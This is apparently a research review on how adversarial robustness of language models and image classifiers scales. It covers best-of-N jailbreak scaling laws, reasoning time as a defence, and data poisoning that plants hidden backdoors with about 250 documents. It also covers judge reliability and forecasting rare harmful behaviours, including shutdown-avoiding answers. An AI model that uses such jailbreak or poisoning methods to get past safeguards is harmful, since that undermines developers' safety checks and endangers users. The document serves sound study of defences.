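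I also doubt that a multiple-choice test measures what makes a person good at this work. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, and less with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters, though they stress that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. They also acknowledge that people, unlike the automated attackers, learn throughout their lives and carry a trick from one kind of request to another. And a person who uses a strong model as an assistant doesn't have a fixed capability. I find the forecast's direction believable for unaided testers who keep using today's methods, but the percentages are guesses.

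### More time to reason

Developers can also make a model more capable without enlarging it by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects resistance to attack in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They varied the amount of reasoning and gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks.

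Many of the tasks Zaremba and colleagues used had one clearly correct answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more. When the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read, more reasoning brought the success rate to zero in most settings.

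The exceptions are at least as informative:

- More reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could freely reword harmful requests. The attacker often found a version that the model's policy allowed but the judge still counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues blame this mismatch, a case of the problem of defining harm, more than a lack of robustness.
- When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't carry out what the attacker wanted.
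- An attacker with access to the model's internal workings could still succeed often at the highest levels of reasoning tested, given enough freedom.
- Some attacks try to make the model reason less. They worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, though a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tested each level with the prompts from the other levels.

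| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. If every attempt at a level has the same chance of success, the average is uncertain by about two attempts at the lowest level and about five at the highest. The overall rise is therefore probably real, but the three middle levels can't be told apart. Prompts found at other levels worked about equally often at the top three levels, so protection against ready-made attacks seems to stop increasing there.

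Reasoning also makes models more accurate when nobody is attacking. More reasoning raised accuracy on images altered to fool another company's model, but also on the unaltered versions. Some of the gain on altered images may therefore reflect a general improvement in accuracy, which Taori and colleagues would subtract before calling a model robust. Zaremba and colleagues plot their results without fitting a formula, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much reasoning is needed to offset a given increase in attacker effort.

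Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason for longer. But the effect reversed if the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning. This can happen because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reveal something it should keep back. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, 100 steps reveal something about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time, even if the final answer is safe.

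*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. The proposed reason is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, adversarial training and reasoning work better together than either would alone, and a developer can't rely on reasoning to make a fragile model robust.

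### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also add harmful material to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) compared 24 models and found that larger ones were more susceptible because they learned harmful behaviour faster from a small amount of harmful data.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that model size had almost no effect. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

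Part of the disagreement comes from whether poisoning is measured as a number of documents or as a share of the training data. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same while the clean text grows twentyfold, the share needed falls to a twentieth. Larger models are then as vulnerable as smaller ones to someone who can plant 250 documents, but much more vulnerable to someone who controls a fixed share of the data. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger models may also learn more from each poisoned document, but the extra clean text may cancel this out by diluting the poison. If the amount of other data stayed the same in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, they would see only the increased learning from each document.

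### Why the direction depends on the threat

Larger models learn more quickly from a few examples, which can help a defender or an attacker, depending on who supplies the examples. This is why larger models needed fewer attacked texts in the adversarial training of Howe and colleagues, and probably why they were easier to poison in the study by Bowen and colleagues. Examples inside a prompt can also help an attacker. Howe and colleagues cite work by Anil and others in which attacks that teach a model through such examples succeeded more often on larger models that can read longer prompts.

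Capability helps the defender when the model knows the rule and only has to apply it correctly. Zaremba and colleagues say their result requires a model that can tell instructions from other text and knows a clear rule it has been given. More reasoning helps the model apply a rule it knows but can't supply a rule it was never given.

Gleave expects strings of meaningless tokens to stop working as attacks with enough adversarial training, but thinks attacks that get a model to play a character might work better on more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues' results count somewhat against the second prediction, because their attackers used role-play and emotional appeals and still did worse against more capable targets. But Panfilov and colleagues held the attacker's capability fixed while the target's increased, and in practice an attacker can switch to a stronger model as soon as one is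 available.

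## Whether attack success follows a law in the attacker's effort

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) found that the negative log of the attack success rate, −log(ASR@N), falls roughly as a power law, a·N^(−b), with the number of attempts N on each harmful request.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested language models with up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 requests, and counted a request as broken if any copy drew a harmful reply. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of the requests were broken within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If the negative logarithm of the success rate is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts, those two points give b = 0.28 and a predicted success rate of 88% at 100,000 attempts. If such extrapolations are reliable, a developer can use a short test to predict how often a much longer attack will succeed.

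### How exponentials add up to a power law

The power law is surprising at first, because simple probability predicts that the chance of every attempt failing should fall faster. If each attempt on one request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which decays exponentially with N. For p = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

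Requests differ in p, however, and the attack success rate is an average over requests:

```
1 − ASR@N  =  E[ (1 − p)^N ]
```

The left side is the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts. The table shows the calculation for three invented requests.

| Attempts | Unbroken, p = 10% | Unbroken, p = 1% | Unbroken, p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
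| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the average falls only by a factor of six, because harder requests remain after the easy ones are gone. After that, the average depends only on the hardest request and falls exponentially with it. If there were always harder requests in the right proportions, the slow decline would continue indefinitely.

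Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out those proportions. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every request with p well above 1/N, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share with p below x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−b). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires this distribution of p. With b = 0.3, for example, half of the requests with p below 1% must also have p below 0.1%.

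The power law that Cubuk and colleagues found for small image changes also came from a density near zero. Their density was roughly flat there, which fixed the exponent at 1. Here the density can be concentrated near zero, and the exponent can be any positive number.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on the data that Hughes and colleagues had collected. On each request, the chance of having no success fell exponentially, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law. The attackers had broken every request on that model within their budget, so none of the requests were very hard for it. The theory explains this exception well, but only after the fact.

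A short test can hardly tell the hardest requests apart. A request that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts shows no success in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and one that succeeds on 0.001% almost always shows none. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to the success rates of all the requests and used it to estimate the part too small to observe. In simulations with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight line fitted to the curve.

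The derivation also assumes that the N attempts differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that this requires some randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same reply, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests.

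### Three assumptions about the hardest requests

Three groups published rival laws in 2026. All of them start from the average above, and they disagree about how p behaves near zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

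```
1 − ASR@N  ≈  Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)
```

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent is fixed at α, so the unbroken share falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. Feng and colleagues chose the Beta distribution mainly because it is mathematically convenient for trials that either succeed or fail. They don't derive it from anything about language models.

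Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for the possibility that no request is perfectly safe. If p never falls below a certain level, the law gains a second factor:

```
1 − ASR@N  ≈  C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)
```

Here e^(−μ) is the least upper bound, across requests, on the chance of a safe reply. When μ is zero, some requests have a chance arbitrarily close to 1, and the power law remains. When μ is positive, the exponential factor dominates once N exceeds about 1/μ.

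Halder and colleagues found a power law when they sent requests unaltered. When they added text chosen by an automated search, the curve became exponential for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to a power law for a stronger GPT model. They explain this with a model from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. In it, the possible replies to a prompt form many clusters, some of them unsafe, and the attack shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. Some prompts remain almost perfectly safe if the shift is weak, but none do if it is strong.

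Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, also borrows from the physics of glasses but reaches a different law. A harmful reply has to get past two barriers:

```
p  =  e^(−a − h/T)
```

The barrier a is a property of the request, and h depends on how the attacker alters the request. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Across requests, the values of a follow a bell curve. For each request, h varies at random from one altered copy to the next, and its average differs between requests. Biroli uses five parameters: the mean and spread of a, the mean and spread of the quantity that sets the size of h, and the correlation between a and that quantity.

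When one averages over the altered copies, the logarithm of p also approximately follows a bell curve across requests. The curve's tail thins out faster than any power law, so very hard requests become rare more and more quickly, and the exponent rises with N instead of staying fixed.

Biroli measured this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two judges. The table gives the local exponent, which is the slope of the unbroken share on logarithmic axes near each number of attempts.

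| Attempts | Measured, lenient judge | Measured, strict judge | Biroli's law, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about two, and with an exponent of 0.89, by a factor of almost eight. The power law of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gives slopes between 0.13 and 0.28 over the same range. The exponent therefore clearly changes for this model and this attack.

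### What the choice does to a forecast

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is then 1.69, and the formula gives

```
N = 100:      1 − 1.69 · 100^(−0.4)    =  73%
N = 1,000:    1 − 1.69 · 1,000^(−0.4)  =  89%
ASR = 99%:    N = (1.69/0.01)^(1/0.4)  ≈  370,000
```

The last figure depends almost entirely on requests that are still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The first row of the table below uses the Beta law, and the other rows change only the assumption about the hardest requests.

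| Assumption about p near zero | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 73% | 89% | 370,000 |
| Bell curve for log p, matched to the first two figures | 73% | 89% | 55,000 |
| Beta, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on every attempt | 73% | 90% | 13,000 |
| Beta for 98% of requests, with 2% that never break | 72% | 88% | never reached |

The third row is Halder's law with μ = 0.0001. The fourth is an extension that Feng and colleagues themselves describe for requests that a filter always blocks.

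No realistic test at 1,000 attempts could distinguish between these rows. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population, a success rate of 89% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, larger than the differences in the third column. Even if the Beta law holds, predicting how many attempts are needed requires a very precise estimate of the exponent. If the success rate at 100 attempts stays at 73%, reaching 99% takes about 1.2 million attempts when α is 0.35 instead of 0.4, and about 150,000 when α is 0.45.

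### Forecasts and outcomes

Hughes and colleagues tested their power law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after many more. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for speech at 7,200 attempts. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

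Feng and colleagues ran a more varied test with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges, twelve combinations in all. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true rates. Then they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. They took the unbroken share measured at 100 attempts and extended it with the fitted exponent:

```
1 − ASR@1000  =  (1 − ASR@100) · (100/1,000)^α
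```

The mean error was 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve published errors average 1.66.) The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes each request's true success rate equals the observed rate. A request with p = 0.3% shows no success in 100 attempts about 74% of the time. The baseline then puts its success rate at zero, although 1,000 attempts would break it 95% of the time.

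Five of the twelve true success rates were above 98%, which left little to predict. The mean error across the other seven was 2.3 percentage points. Errors in percentage points also look small when attacks succeed on nearly every request. In one case Feng and colleagues predicted 96.4% and the true rate was 97.55%, an error of about one point, but they overestimated the share of requests on which the attack failed by nearly 50%.

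The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The remaining forecast errors were mostly underestimates, as they had been for Hughes and colleagues. A rising exponent would produce such underestimates.

The exponent also changed with the attack. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with the same judge, α was 1.44, 0.81 and 0.64 for the three attacks. Hughes and colleagues had found similar slopes for many models, but with a single kind of attack. This variation matters for ranking threats, because the attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt can be the less successful one after many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, text written by a model trained to attack had a fitted success rate of about 27% on the first attempt, compared with 15% for random alterations of the kind Hughes and colleagues used. By the fifteenth attempt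 the random alterations had overtaken it, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

Biroli's test extends further. The attack added random noise to the numerical form of each request. Biroli fitted the law to 100 noisy copies of each of 400 requests, and a separate run used 10,000 copies. Biroli measures error as the difference in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share, so an error of 0.3 is a factor of two.

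| Model | Error of Biroli's law | Error of the Beta law |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.09 (a factor of 1.2) | 0.22 (a factor of 1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 (a factor of 1.2) | 0.29 (a factor of 1.9) |

These are good results, but the step from 100 to 10,000 is smaller than it sounds, because Biroli drew 300 replies to each of the 100 noisy copies. That is 30,000 replies per request, while the run being predicted had only 10,000. The law therefore extrapolates correctly to new copies, but it doesn't let a developer predict the result of many attempts from a few, as Feng and colleagues want.

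The fitting method mattered as much as the law. In the first version of the paper, Biroli dropped requests with fewer than three successes. The later version keeps them and uses the fact that attacks on them rarely or never succeeded. This makes the forecast much better because the hardest requests determine the far end of the curve. When both judges had to agree that a reply was harmful, Biroli's law with the old method had larger errors than the Beta law on both models (0.17 against 0.10, and 0.22 against 0.15). With the new method, its errors were 0.02.

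Biroli also fitted the law on half of the requests and predicted the other half. Most errors were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for the Beta law. But for the 3B model with the lenient judge, the error was 0.46, or a factor of almost three, because one or two requests dominated the tail of each half. The Beta law's error in that case was 0.59.

Of the two barriers, only h is divided by the temperature, so measurements at one temperature should determine the success rate at another. A fitted curve alone could not give this prediction. For a request with a = 1.8 and a success rate of 5% at T = 1, Biroli's formula predicts 1.5% at T = 0.5, whereas a formula in which temperature affects both barriers predicts 0.25%. At four new temperatures, the error of Biroli's formula was between an eighth and a quarter of the other's. Few proposals in this field have passed a test of their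 mechanism as well as their curve. However, the evidence covers open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the temperature test used only one of them.

### Whether the exponential turn is real

Biroli's data also turn exponential eventually, which Biroli attributes to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break even that one, the average follows that request's exponential, as in the last row of the three-request table. To check this, Biroli computed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. The turn came later in larger subsets, as expected if the benchmark's size causes it. If p had a real floor, adding requests would not move the turn.

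Halder and colleagues described their results in June 2026, before Biroli's paper, so they do not address this objection. Their comparison of requests with and without added text could reflect either a real effect or the benchmark, because a stronger attack also raises p for the hardest request, which brings the turn forward even if the benchmark is the cause. Biroli's model also leaves out attacks that search step by step for effective text, which Halder and colleagues used. Their experiment is worth repeating with several times as many requests to see whether the turn moves.

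A third possibility is that the judge causes the turn to an exponential curve, because false flags set a minimum for the measured success rates. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless replies on every request, the curve turns exponential after about 330 attempts, as in Halder's law, even if some requests are perfectly safe. Halder and colleagues used a small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge in their main comparison. Such errors should also affect unaltered requests, which counts against this explanation unless the judge errs more often on the odd replies an attack produces than on plain refusals.

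In Biroli's own data, the position of the turn depended heavily on the judge. On the 3B model, it came after about 110 attempts with the lenient judge, but the fitted law puts it near 20,000 with the strict one, beyond the experiment's 10,000 attempts.

### A judge audit and the fitted constants

The lenient judge is Granite Guardian, and the strict one is the classifier that comes with the HarmBench benchmark. On the same 12 million replies from the 3B model, Granite flagged 4.4% as harmful and HarmBench 0.3%. Biroli then had people label 500 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. The labellers agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's.

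| | Granite | HarmBench | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged as harmful | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Flags upheld by people | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Fitted success rate on a typical request, 3B model | 1 in 22 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Fitted success rate on a typical request, 7B model | 1 in 81 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 850 |

Changing the judge changed the law's constants but not its form. Under the two stricter sets of labels, forecasts to 10,000 attempts had errors between 0.02 and 0.03. But a typical request on the 3B model looks about 30 times harder to break with HarmBench's labels than with Granite's. The ranking of the two models also reverses, with the 7B model seeming more resistant under Granite's labels and the 3B model under the other two sets. The comparison between models is loose because the strength of the noise differed between them, but the noise was the same for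 every judge.

Granite did worst on the hardest requests. Of 97 replies to the 20 hardest that Granite alone had flagged, people found only 2 harmful. The early exponential turn in Granite's results therefore mostly marks the point at which it had mistakenly counted every request as broken.

The strict labels may still be far from the truth. People also found 3 harmful replies among 96 that both judges had labelled harmless. About 95% of all replies fall into that group, so at this rate the judges would together have missed roughly 120,000 harmful replies in the 10,000-copy run, four times the 29,000 or so among the flagged replies. This estimate rests on only three replies, and the harmful share of the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Still, the true success rates could be well above those implied by HarmBench's labels, and some requests counted as never broken may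 have been broken many times.

False flags can also bend a curve downward. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the judge reported a success, and afterwards reviewed the successes by hand. When they overturned one, they counted the request as unbroken even though it had not received its remaining attempts. Some of their curves, such as the one for Claude 3 Opus, therefore flatten at large N, which wrongly suggests that attack success has reached a limit.

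The constants also depend on the list of requests, as Feng and colleagues say of theirs. On a second benchmark, using Granite's labels, Biroli found that typical success rates ranged from about 2% to 7% across categories of harm. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the law but publish different constants for the same model, because one used a stricter judge or a list with more easy requests.

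### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A company that releases a model needs to know how badly the model will behave on the worst of the billions of prompts users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from a few hundred or thousand prompts. They measure the probability p that each prompt produces some unwanted behaviour, then study how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts.

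They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions,

```
−log Q(n)  ≈  c · n^(−k)
```

This has the same form as the law of Hughes and colleagues, but it describes the most dangerous prompt instead of the average request. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has p above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has p above 1%. The natural logarithms of these two probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so each tenfold increase in n reduces −log Q by a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have p near 5%, and the worst of 100,000 near 13%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in their sample, since lower values contain little information about the extreme.

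They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. The baseline also underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, against 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

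Most of these tests tracked the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but can be extremely small. In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale word. The average error in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

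Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. They did not test attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, which they name as a limitation. A company could reasonably use the method for accidents and casual misuse, but it gives no assurance against a determined attacker, for the same reasons as any other law fitted to old attacks.

### Effort measured in compute

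Attempts are an awkward unit of effort, because one attempt can take far more computation than another. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead measures the effort of four types of attack in FLOPs. It fits attack success against compute with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Attacks that use a language model to reword the prompt were generally more successful with the same compute than attacks that optimise text mathematically. Models were easier to jailbreak with requests for misinformation than with other kinds of request.

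The saturating exponential that Wang and colleagues found would be incompatible with a power law if attempts were independent, because the formula for independent attempts gives that curve only when all breakable requests have the same p and the rest never break. But most of the attacks they studied improve a prompt step by step, so later steps depend on earlier ones and the formula doesn't apply. They also measured a success score, which may not behave like the share of broken requests. Howe and colleagues, who measured attack compute against classifiers, had fitted a power law for the odds of success.

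Anyone using any of these laws to set a safety margin must therefore specify the attack as well as the attacker's budget. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with another known attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of the requests fell from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the first attack alone could have been accurate for that attack at every number of attempts and still overstated the effort required by a factor of about twenty.

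## Whether one cause explains adversarial examples

Newton's explanation of Kepler's rule showed when the rule would be slightly wrong, which the measurements alone could not show. The fitted laws of robustness lack such an explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their curve to particular networks and images, and the curve doesn't show how far beyond them it holds. If researchers knew why adversarial examples exist, they could check whether the same cause was present in a new model or under a new attack.

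### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely non-linear, as researchers had first guessed. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε increases the output by ε·m·n.

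In the table, ε = 8/255 and every weight has a size of 0.01. The last column shows the typical effect of changes of the same size in random directions, which mostly cancel each other out.

| Input values | Change in output, attack | Change in output, random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 47 | 0.12 |

The effect of the attack grows in proportion to n and the effect of random changes only in proportion to √n, so on CIFAR-10 the attack is about 55 times as strong. But a large n does not by itself make a classifier fragile, because the score on the unaltered image can grow too. If a picture has four times as many pixels, the attacker's changes add up to four times as much, but the evidence for the right class may also add up to four times as much.

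For a linear classifier with two classes, the explanation is exact. An attack can change an image's predicted class when the image's score is closer to the boundary than ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so we can calculate robust accuracy from the weights and the test images without running an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with ε set to a quarter of the full brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

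For deep networks, the main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that changing an input by a single step, calculated as if the network were linear, fools so many of them. The paper also reports training a network on digits with random changes as large as the attacker's. That network still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training, as one would expect if random changes cancel out and the attacker's changes add up.

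*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, though it proposed a rival. The most direct test came later, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are made of flat regions joined at creases. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its attacked copy would lie in the same flat region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path toward the attacked copy crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That somewhat overstates the result, because a network's output can bend slightly at many creases and still be nearly linear. But the finding means that the exact calculation for linear classifiers doesn't carry over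 to deep networks.

The explanation also leaves open why a network gives weight to so many details that people ignore.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those details really do predict the label. They call any number that one can calculate from an image a feature, f(x). With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define

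```
useful feature:   the average of y·f(x) is above 0
robust feature:   the average is still above 0 after the worst permitted change to each x
```

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on unmodified inputs but not under attack. If y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses both robust and non-robust features.

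Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry real information:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as cat.
2. Find a small change that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on nothing but images made this way.
5. Test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

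If the changes were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
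| Altered images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Gabriel Goh found a flaw in the version with random labels. The alterations can slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, and a network can get a little accuracy from these alone. The result with fixed labels is harder to explain this way. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats. The network trained on fixed labels still scored 43.7%.

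Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, so changing the data was enough to make the network more robust.

Preetum Nakkiran provided the strongest counterexample by constructing adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that vulnerability may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws in one particular set of weights. A law based only on non-robust features would not account for them.

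The explanation predicted that the new network would beat guessing, but not that it would score 63.3%. It gives exact numbers only for simple data, where each class is a Gaussian cloud. Let s be the variance of the data in one direction and C the price the attacker pays for distance. The attack then raises the loss in proportion to the sum, over all directions, of

```
( C·s / (C·s − 1) )²  −  1
```

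With C = 20 and two directions of variance 1, the sum is 0.22. If the variances are instead 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the sum is 3.05, about 14 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction, which is the non-robust feature, because a step there that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with the spread of the data.

### Features that share directions inside a network

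ResNet-18, a common image network, computes a thousand class scores from only 512 internal numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so the directions for some classes must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition. It usually works because any one image contains few of the features, so they seldom interfere.

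An attacker can make all the overlapping features interfere at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1. Changing the target feature directly shifts its reading by 0.1. Changing the other 50 in the right directions shifts it by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the sum of small effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described, but here the small weights exist because the network had to save space.

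*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When each feature was rarely present, the networks represented more features in that layer. Their vulnerability to attack rose more than threefold and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

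Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further with networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet-18, whose true features are unknown, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions. The autoencoder was more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't vary superposition directly in ResNet-18, so this experiment can't show that it causes the vulnerability.

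Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict the attacks themselves. Their small networks add up evidence for each of k classes through a layer with m dimensions. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the correct class and the attacker's target, the best attack is proportional to

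```
Wᵀ (w_k − w_j)
```

They compared this direction with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. The network is linear, so the formula is its gradient, which PGD follows. The two directions should therefore match closely whether or not the features overlapped.

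Their other experiments are better evidence that overlap matters. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They also trained networks from different random starting points and tested whether an attack on one worked on another. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently and 5% of the attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

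For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output and used the final weights to predict how an attack would affect the classes other than the correct one and the attack's target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but 0.16 when it had 10, one per class. The prediction therefore worked best for networks too inaccurate to be practical, since the one with 2 dimensions classified only 58.7% of unattacked images correctly. But it can also work for wide networks that use few of their dimensions. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

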